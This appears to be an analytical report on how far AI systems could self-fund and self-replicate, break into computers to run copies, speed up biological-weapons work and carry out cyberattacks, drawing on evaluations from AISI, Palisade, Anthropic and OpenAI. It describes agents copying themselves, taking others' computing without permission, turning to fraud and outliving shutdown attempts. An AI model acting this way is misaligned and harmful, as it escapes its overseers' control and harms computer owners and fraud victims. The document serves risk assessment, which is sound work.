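A person could also cover the shortfall. One A100 costs about $9,000 to $18,000 a year, so an enthusiast could afford to keep a small model running, and breaking even would then not be a precondition. Qu and colleagues expect that developers will at first prefer arrangements that give them a share of the income. If the agent and its copies all use one wallet, the developer can also hinder them by withdrawing the money. The developer loses that control if each copy has its own wallet, but might still choose this setup for an experiment or to avoid being traced.

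### The skills needed to make copies

An AI agent with enough money would still have to use it to make working copies of itself. RepliBench, a set of tasks from the UK AI Security Institute, tests some of the skills this requires, including buying computing power from a cloud company and passing financial services' identity checks. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

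The 60% is an average across separate tasks, not the chance that a model could copy itself from start to finish. A model could average 60% and still fail every time at a step that all the others depend on. In the tests from the third quarter of 2025, the leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the computers where those copies ran. Buying something in a simplified test is very different from earning a profit month after month, so these results are only limited evidence that money is one of the easier obstacles.

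Where possible, the tests also use simulated payment companies and cloud providers, which removes some of the difficulties an agent would face outside the laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute therefore concludes that a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot copy itself unaided, but that one that can do them all may still fail in practice. In December 2025 the institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. It had also found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

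### Taking computers instead of renting them

An agent that uses other people's computers without permission does not need to earn money to rent them. This reduces the largest cost in its break-even condition to almost nothing. It is another case of substitution, with technical skill replacing money.

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested this in a controlled experiment published in May 2026. They asked models to break into a computer and install a working copy of an AI model on it. Excluding refusals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded 81% of the time. Opus 4 broke into the target in every attempt but usually failed at the later steps. Models in the British tests had also been weak at installing copies, but given this improvement, analysts should no longer count that difficulty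 as an obstacle.

The experiment left out several other obstacles. Each target had a deliberate flaw and none of the defences companies normally use, and the researchers told the models which computer to attack. The Claude models installed copies of a smaller open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights. A leading model acting on its own would have to steal or recreate its weights before it could copy itself.

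A stolen computer is useful to an AI agent only if it has suitable processors, and few computers reachable from the internet do. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding suitable computers that an agent could break into. The owners of these computers would also have a strong reason to shut down the agent's copies. At the average B300 rental price in November, an agent secretly using eight of those processors would be taking about $58 worth of computing an hour from a company that could otherwise rent them out. An agent that avoids paying for computing may therefore have to replace its copies much more often.

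### What would keep the operation small

Sellers of computing can refuse to deal with an agent even if it can pay. An agent has no legal identity, which makes it hard to open a bank account, so Qu and colleagues expect it to use cryptocurrency. Nobody can shut down a cryptocurrency wallet the way a bank can close an account, and some companies already accept cryptocurrency for computing or access to AI models. But a cloud company can still close the agent's account and stop the copy running there, however much money the agent has. The agent would then continue only if it had another copy elsewhere.

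Governments can press sellers to check their customers. In autumn 2026 the US government announced a forthcoming global crackdown on data centres that let Chinese companies remotely use advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. A data centre could comply only by finding out who its customers are, though the plan is not aimed at rogue AI agents. Restrictions can also lower prices. The Business Times reports that the B300 became 7% cheaper as data centres that had counted on Chinese customers looked for others. An AI agent that passed as an ordinary business would benefit from the lower price too.

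A larger operation would also be easier to detect. A customer spending $240 million a year to rent 10,000 processors would attract the attention of sellers, tax authorities and probably the police. Renting eight processors is unremarkable, so the agent could divide itself among 1,250 small customers, but each would need an account, a convincing identity and an income. If they all used the same methods, an investigator who caught one might learn how to find the rest. People would then shut copies down at a faster rate as the operation grew, and the number of copies might level off long before it reached thousands.

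Qu and colleagues reply that such controls would make self-funding agents less common but wouldn't eliminate them, and that even a few could matter. They point to early computer viruses, which seemed marginal at first but had lasting effects. This is a good reason not to dismiss a handful of surviving agents, which might commit a lot of fraud. The argument is weaker for outcomes that require thousands of copies, such as taking control of a country, because the limit on numbers is itself the obstacle to those outcomes.

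Competition may keep an agent's earnings down even if nobody notices it. A company can use a similar model to do any legal work the agent can do, openly and at lower cost. In January 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, H100s cost $2.20 to $3.00 an hour on demand but only $1.50 to $2.05 under one type of longer contract. Eight H100s would cost a company with that contract $12 to $16.40 an hour, and an agent that could not sign one $17.60 to $24. If both charged $17 for an hour of work, the company would make a profit and the agent would lose money. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, or only some of the time. But companies would have strong reason to enter a profitable field too, so an agent might have to keep finding new ones.

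Crime is the main exception, because lawful companies do not compete there. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent whose goal is revenue may turn to spam or fraud if they pay better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. But human criminals can use AI for the same frauds, so the agent would still face competition. Fraud would also give victims a reason to look for the agent, which honest freelance work would not.

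## Which barriers in science and manufacturing would slow even a very capable AI?

An AI with plenty of money and computing power might still have to wait weeks for cells to grow or years for a factory to open. People who doubt that an AI could cause a catastrophe within days often point to these delays. They accept that an AI might think much faster than people, but argue that it could learn new facts about the physical world only through experiments, which faster thinking doesn't speed up.

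Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, turned this argument into a model in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), using drug discovery as an example. Chemists could consider roughly 10^33 molecules as possible drugs. Making one takes days or weeks, testing whether it is toxic takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. A more intelligent chemist would waste less time on bad candidates but would still have to wait for each result. Many experiments also have to happen in order, because the result of one determines what is worth testing next.

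Scaling up production also takes time. If an industry can double its output once a year, going from one tonne to a thousand takes about ten doublings, or ten years. An AI that cut each doubling to three months would still need about two and a half years. It could avoid the wait by using existing factories, but gaining control of them is a separate obstacle.

### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

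Luuk separates three things that people often combine under "intelligence". In his terms, *intelligence* (I) is how well an AI picks hypotheses that turn out to be right. *Knowledge* (K) is what it can use from the start, without running experiments or breaking into anything. *Control* (C) is the set of actions it is able and permitted to take. He scores each from 0 to 1 and combines them:

impact = IKC + KC + C

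The first term covers new discoveries, the second covers known procedures, and the third covers harm that access alone makes possible. Every term includes C, so an AI that controls nothing has no impact, however intelligent it is.

Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, not a measured law. This matters because the formula makes intelligence look weak by construction. If knowledge and control stay fixed, raising intelligence from 0 to 1 can increase the total by at most half. The usual worry is that a very intelligent AI would use its intelligence to gain knowledge and control over time, which Luuk covers with six conditions.

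| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| T1 | A superintelligent AI exists |
| T2 | It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe (T2a), or it does not (T2b) |
| T3 | If it does not, it learns the rest quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b) |
| T4 | It turns this knowledge into enough control quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b) |
| T5 | Enough knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe |
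| T6 | It misuses that ability quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c) |

"Quickly" means within minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slowly" means over months to years. A fast catastrophe follows if

T1 AND (T2a OR (T2b AND T3a)) AND T4a AND T5 AND T6a

These conditions are jointly sufficient but not necessary, since a catastrophe could also happen by accident or take several years. Luuk's main claim is that T3a usually fails when the missing knowledge is about the physical world. If he is right, an AI that had to invent a new physical technology could not cause a catastrophe within days, though it might within a few years. People would have more time to respond if they noticed what was happening and could still stop it.

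The claim also allows for two faster routes. The means of causing a catastrophe may already exist, in which case the AI only needs access to them. The attack may also take place entirely on computers, where an AI can test an idea in seconds. Luuk accepts that his argument is weakest for such digital attacks.

### How much time better choices save

Luuk represents intelligence by β, the chance that an agent picks the best hypothesis available. The rest of the time it picks at random, and a fraction r of all the hypotheses would work. The chance that any one test succeeds is therefore β + (1 − β)r. Comparing two agents gives the speed-up:

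M = [β_high + (1 − β_high)r] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)r]

Suppose a superintelligent AI has a β of 0.9, an ordinary researcher has a β of 0.1, and 5% of hypotheses would work. The AI's tests succeed 90.5% of the time and the researcher's 14.5%, so the AI is about 6.2 times as fast. If half of all hypotheses would work, the AI is only 1.7 times as fast, because guessing would often succeed too. As hypotheses that would work become rarer, the speed-up approaches a limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

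Luuk then simulated agents working through 100 hypotheses, some of which they could test only after confirming others. Most scenarios also included hundreds of dead ends, and some included ten *chokepoints*, steps that required a slow authorisation. The table gives the average time each agent took to make every discovery it could.

| Scenario | Ordinary agent (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (β = 0.9) | Speed-up |
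|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no dead ends | 22 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, many dead ends | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, little knowledge | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, little knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The speed-ups range from 1.8 to 8.9, below the ceiling of 9. Even a perfect agent (β = 1) took 902 units of time in the physical setting without chokepoints, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

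Luuk sees a dilemma for anyone who expects a fast catastrophe, because superintelligence helps a lot only when the remaining problems are hard, and hard problems in the physical world also tend to need slow experiments.

He also concludes that chokepoints hinder intelligent agents disproportionately. In the digital setting, chokepoints made the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the ordinary agent 1.6 times as long, which reduced the superintelligent agent's relative lead. But they added less time to the superintelligent agent's total (41 units) than to the ordinary agent's (56 units).

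### What the simulation takes for granted

The difference between 902 and 9.4 comes almost entirely from Luuk's decision to make each physical test take 100 times as long as a digital one, since the perfect agent needed about nine tests in either setting. The simulation therefore shows what would happen if intelligence could not shorten an experiment, but not whether that is true. Luuk calls the fixed test time his model's strongest structural assumption and concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster.

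The ceiling of 9 is also an input, because it is the ratio of the two values of β. Nobody has measured β for a human scientist or an AI. When Luuk compared the superintelligent agent with one whose β was 0.009, the ceiling rose to 100 and the largest simulated speed-up rose to 55.

The units also don't correspond to any particular length of time. If a physical test takes a day, 902 units is about nine days, which Luuk would count as fast. If a test takes a month, the same work takes about nine months. To apply the argument to a real scenario, an analyst would need to know how many tests must be done in sequence and how long each one takes.

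### Could an AI manage with fewer experiments?

One reply to Luuk is that a superintelligent AI could replace many experiments with reasoning or simulation. Nick Bostrom has argued that such an AI might infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk answers with the example of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but did not detect until 2012.

The example shows that proving a correct theory can take decades. But people can build a device without proving every idea behind it. An engineer who trusts a simulation can skip testing individual parts and test only the finished product, whereas agents in Luuk's model have to confirm every step. People would first have to check the simulation against real experiments, as Luuk says of any new method, but they might have to do this only once.

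Suppose a project needs 20 tests in a row of 30 days each, or 600 days in total. If an AI first spends 90 days developing a method that cuts each test to three days, the project still takes 150 days, a quarter of the original time.

An AI could also save time by running many experiments at once. In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed experiments and a robotic laboratory carried out more than 36,000 of them. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the project reduced the cost of making a protein from $698 to $422 a gram. If each experiment took an hour, doing them one at a time would have taken about four years. The project took six months. It still needed six rounds of about a month each, because GPT-5 had to see the results of one round before planning the next.

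The project is better evidence about speed than about whether an AI can work without people. Ginkgo's co-founder said that people chose the goal and set the limits, and the largest improvement came in a round when staff had also supplied better materials. Running experiments in parallel also requires equipment and permission to use it, which an AI acting in secret might struggle to get.

How much time an AI saves also depends on whether it chooses the right experiment, and in September 2026 leading agents often did not. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test from the company Gamow Labs, gave agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 40% of the scoring criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but had not applied it, so this weakness may not last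 long. The criteria also reward agreement with the laboratory's actual decision, so an agent could lose marks for a better idea.

The remaining reply is that people may already have discovered everything a catastrophe requires. Luuk accepts that no new research would then be necessary and that the main obstacle would be control. But he says essential details might be missing from the written record, unreliable, or *tacit*, meaning that they involve practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. The importance of tacit knowledge is easiest to study in biological weapons, because several governments and at least one cult have tried to make them.

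### Why a rich cult failed

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, was rich and had members with scientific training. Bleek, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive then known by any non-state group. The cult released anthrax in Tokyo in the early 1990s but harmed no one. According to OODA Loop's *Technical Hurdles Separate Terrorists From Biowarfare*, it had unknowingly bought a harmless strain, and its sprayers kept clogging. It then turned to a chemical weapon, which killed 12 people in 1995.

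Aum's failure is only partial evidence that the need for practical skill would stop a group with access to AI. Its sprayers clogged, and getting equipment to work reliably takes practice and repeated trials. But Aum also bought the wrong strain, a factual mistake that a knowledgeable adviser could have pointed out.

*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that the organisation of a programme matters as much as its members' knowledge. Scientists learn practical skills by working alongside people who already have them, so a programme can fail if its managers keep teams apart or discourage them from discussing mistakes. A secretive group that tells each member as little as possible is harder to betray, but its members also learn less from one another. The paper found that these problems affected small programmes, including Aum Shinrikyo's, in the same way as large ones.

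In a later book, Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) applies the argument to American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes as well as Aum's, and concludes that developing biological weapons is slow and expensive and rarely achieves what its sponsors expect, however much they invest. Five programmes are a small sample, and all began before modern AI. But they include large government programmes, which suggests that amateurs were not the only ones to face these difficulties.

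AI might reduce some of these difficulties. Members of a secret group could get technical advice without asking colleagues or recruiting another expert. However, George Mason University (2024), summarising an interview with Ouagrham-Gormley, reports that AI does not remove the barrier because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that communications technology has already partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. A video, for example, can show a movement that is difficult to describe in writing.

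### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The best direct evidence on whether AI can replace practical experience is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

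Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use the latest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
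| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but the difference was only one person and could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the result for growing cells came close.

Hong and colleagues later combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI would make a beginner 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore moderately reduce a beginner's chance of success, leave it unchanged, or raise it enough to matter. AI users also tended to get further before they stopped. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of AI users completed the step.

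The trial was less informative than planned because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The main result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give a very large benefit, but only weak evidence that they gave none.

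More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits Revill and Jefferson's argument about communications technology.

The conditions were also easier than those of a real plot in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, set up the equipment, hide what they were doing or combine the tasks into one continuous process. But a real group could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and include someone with experience.

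### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that the AI models themselves caused some of the failures. It draws on the participants' notebooks and conversations from one of the core tasks. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

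The original trial's figures, which made practical skill look like the main difficulty, may have understated the success rate in the practical stage. The trial counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials, and only 12 of them (21%) completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, which raises the success rate to as much as 41%.

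If all 60 people who requested any materials had planned correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who planned well were probably also more careful in the laboratory. Even so, part of what looked like a lack of practical skill was bad planning, which AI can improve without doing any physical lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team found, and handle badly written questions better.

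Other tests also suggest that AI helps more with computer work than with hands-on laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which beginners using AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as beginners using only the internet.

Beginners may also get less help from an AI model than it could provide. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a test about solving problems in virology experiments, human experts averaged 22%, beginners with AI scored 28%, and the newest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The beginners may have used older models, but they may also have asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

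### Known weapons and new ones

The AI company Anthropic assesses known and new weapons separately, which roughly matches Luuk's distinction between using existing knowledge (T2a) and having to discover more (T2b). According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, a model has *CB-1* capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic results. *CB-2* concerns weapons that nobody has made before.

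In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it had not reached CB-2. It called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, it deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a model with CB-1 capabilities, according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*.

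These findings do not contradict the trial by Hong and colleagues, because the models are about a year newer and the decision to treat a model as having a capability can be a precaution. Developers can make that decision without anyone having watched a beginner make a weapon with the model's help. Still, given that decision, an analyst should not use the 2025 trial to conclude that current models provide little help with known weapons.

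The CB-2 findings fit Luuk's view that inventing something new is harder than following a known procedure, but they also depend on where Anthropic sets the threshold. An earlier definition referred to helping teams that had moderate resources and expert support. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records a later version, under which a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording appears harder to meet, because a model could greatly speed up an expert team without replacing its best members.

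Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's later conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 either, and noted that the conclusion depended heavily on evaluations run by people. These evaluations can capture judgement that an automated test would miss, but repeating them for each new model is slow.

The 2026 review suggests that people with some training may gain more from AI than beginners because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. In September, Anthropic described five cases in which it had banned users whose work could have supported biological weapons development. All five involved working scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic could not say that any of them intended harm, so the cases are evidence only about who uses AI for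 advanced biology.

By early November 2026, no laboratory trial comparable to the one by Hong and colleagues appeared to have tested 2026 models. The AI company Reflection had run a small trial of its Beam model, in which beginners had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory project. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, so the trial could not measure practical skill or access to materials. The trial compared Beam with another AI model, Kimi K3, which can show whether releasing Beam would add to the existing danger, but not how much either model helps a beginner who would otherwise have only the internet. Reflection was still in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

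## How quickly have the technical barriers to cyberattack fallen?

Cyberattacks involve little of the waiting that slows laboratory work, and progress is easier to measure than in biology. Researchers can build a network that nobody depends on, tell a model to break into it, and count how often it succeeds. The equivalent test with a pathogen would be unsafe.

### Where the costs of an attack lie

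*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's method for finding the bottlenecks in a cyberattack. The method is based on the idea that complex attacks have been rare partly because they take a lot of time and expertise. For example, an expert may need months to find a flaw that the software's makers don't know about. If AI greatly reduces the work involved, many more people will be able to carry out complex attacks.

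The method has four stages. The first is to choose a representative set of attacks. The DeepMind team drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, and on Google's records of past breaches to choose seven types of attack. These include phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files) and floods of traffic that knock a website offline. The team then estimates what each phase of an attack costs, tests AI models on the expensive phases, and uses the scores to judge how much cheaper AI could make each type of attack.

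Ten security experts at Google studied thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onwards and estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google specialist of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. The team priced the work at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of the cost |
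|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tools | 9 | 36% |
| Studying the target | 7 | 19% |
| Achieving the attack's purpose | 5 | 18% |
| Using a flaw to break in | 4 | 10% |
| Getting the tools to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Communicating with the tools | 3 | 6% |
| Installing them so that access lasts | 2 | 3% |

Preparation and research thus account for more than half of the cost. The sample is small enough that removing one case, the 2020 SolarWinds attack, lowers the share for achieving an attack's purpose from 18% to 11%. The estimates also assume a skilled attacker. A beginner might be unable to complete some phases at any price, so even the cheapest phase in the table could stop them.

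### Why the dearest phase matters

The saving from AI is the phase's share of the total cost multiplied by the fraction of that phase's cost that AI removes. Suppose an attack costs $200,000, divided as in this invented example:

| Phase | Without AI | AI does the cheapest phase for nothing | AI cuts the dearest phase by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
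| Preparing the tools | $120,000 | $120,000 | $12,000 |
| Breaking in | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Keeping access | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Achieving the purpose | $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $196,000 | $92,000 |

Eliminating the cost of keeping access would reduce the total cost by 2%, which would hardly affect anyone's plans. Cutting the cost of the tools by 90% would reduce the total by 54%, enough for a gang with $100,000 to afford the attack. Studying the target would then be the bottleneck, at 43% of the remaining cost, so further improvements in tool-making would achieve little.

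An analyst needs to know each phase's chance of success as well as its cost, because a cheap phase may often fail. Suppose defenders notice the intruder in 80% of attempts while the gang is trying to keep its access, and the gang pays for every phase each time. A successful attack then costs $1 million on average. Cutting the cost of the tools reduces that to $460,000, but an AI that saved no money and only raised the chance of going unnoticed from 20% to 80% would reduce it to $250,000.

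To test the resource-intensive phases of an attack, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 exercises from a private collection, so that a model could not have seen the answers during training. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model, solved 11: both of the simplest, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding detection and identification, but only about 6% at exploiting flaws. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations on an approach that had failed. The team concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and that this model could not give them a breakthrough.

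That was a reasonable reading of the scores in 2025, but they are weak evidence of what current models can do. Gemini could also issue only 30 commands per exercise, which may have lowered its scores.

### From one exercise to a whole attack

The experts' estimates imply that if AI did all the tool preparation for free, an attacker could carry out about three average attacks with the resources now needed for two. AI would have to take over almost every phase to make attacks nearly free, and separate exercises cannot show whether a model can link the phases together.

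The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to measure how quickly these barriers have fallen. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI later also used Cooling Tower, which simulates an organisation that runs industrial equipment, and Zero Energy, a much better protected network.

| Reported | Model | Network | Result |
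|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Averaged 16 of 32 steps |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, averaged 22 steps |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | Finished 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | Finished 3 of 10 |
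| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never finished |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished 12 of 12 |

The rise from three successes in ten attempts to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good models could easily differ by that much. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

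AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* lists several ways in which The Last Ones is easier than a real target. The network has no defenders and lacks common defensive tools, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The researchers also gave the models access to the network and told them to attack it. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access, but AISI could not say how it would do against a well-defended one.

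AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range, to try to answer that question. A security company, SpecterOps, helped, and they did not deliberately leave a way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the goal, and that AISI expected no publicly available model to solve it in 2026. Two models then solved it in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At the salary in the DeepMind study, $168 would pay for about 40 minutes of an expert's time.

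The simulation still lacked some real-world obstacles. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team, real users or cloud services. AISI had turned off one of Windows' standard defences for technical reasons and tested both models without their cyber safeguards. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no passwords. The result is strong evidence about what these models can do inside a well-protected network, but much weaker evidence that they could get into one from outside or avoid a competent security team. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the next version of Zero Energy will test starting points inside and outside the network.

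### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI classifies its models' cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It first treated a model as "High" in February 2026. The level above is "Critical", and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help;
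- given only a general goal, it can devise new strategies for attacking well-protected targets and carry them out from start to finish.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra, a model still in development. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with stronger safeguards. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, as Critical. OpenAI had rated its predecessor High.

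The move from High to Critical took about seven months. A company sets and applies these levels itself, so the interval is only a rough measure of progress. But outside evidence now supports the Critical rating. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers said their December results were consistent with both Astra models being Critical.

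### The argument from inability

A developer can argue that a system is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) calls this an argument from inability and distinguishes it from arguments that controls would prevent the harm, that the system would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

The argument from inability relies on an AND in the fault tree, meaning that the attack requires every condition to be met. If the model cannot meet one of them, nobody has to examine its motives or the other conditions, which makes the argument attractive for weak models. But it holds only if the attack needs the missing ability, the testers saw the best the model could do, and nothing important has changed since the tests.

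An argument that a model cannot carry out a real attack needs a test that is easier than that attack. For example, a model that cannot break into an undefended network is unlikely to break into a defended one. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is much less reassuring, because real targets may be easier. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

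Tests can also understate what a model can do. AISI limits models to 2.5 million *tokens* (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) on the short exercises it uses to track progress. It allows up to 100 million on its simulated networks, and recent models were still improving at that limit. Better tools or advice from a human expert could raise performance further. A developer whose model tests just short of a dangerous level should therefore assume that a determined user could get it to that level.

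The faster capabilities grow, the sooner a judgment that models are not yet dangerous expires. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures how long human experts need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this time was 16 minutes. Suppose a developer had decided that models become dangerous at eight hours, which is 30 times as long, or about 4.9 doublings. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this time doubled every 8 months, so the developer could have expected models to stay below eight hours for about 39 months. To allow for the test understating the model's ability by a factor of four, the developer would have subtracted two doublings, leaving about 23 months.

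Both figures would have been far too long. By May 2026, about eight months after the release of Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of AISI's tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Six tasks are too few to measure the model's limit, but enough to show that the trend predicted progress poorly. In February, AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, but even that estimate would have given about 14 months with the same margin.

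A fixed expiry date is therefore less reliable than a rule that the finding lapses whenever something relevant changes. A new version of the same model should count as a relevant change, since AISI's results for Mythos Preview changed within weeks. Better tools or a large increase in the computing budget should count too. A new model can change the result completely. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it in every completed run.

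Once a model has the ability, the developer has to rely on other obstacles, such as refusals and monitoring. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring and other safeguards would have to catch the remaining one in twelve or so. These obstacles are also temporary, because they work only on models that a company keeps on its own computers, and Diario TI reports that Haigh expects open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, to match the Astra results during 2027.

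### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and some defenders now have access to more capable versions than the public. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a report that the Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. The ability to find flaws first is the best reason to expect AI to help defenders in the long run, because once everyone has installed a fix, the flaw is no use to any attacker, however capable.

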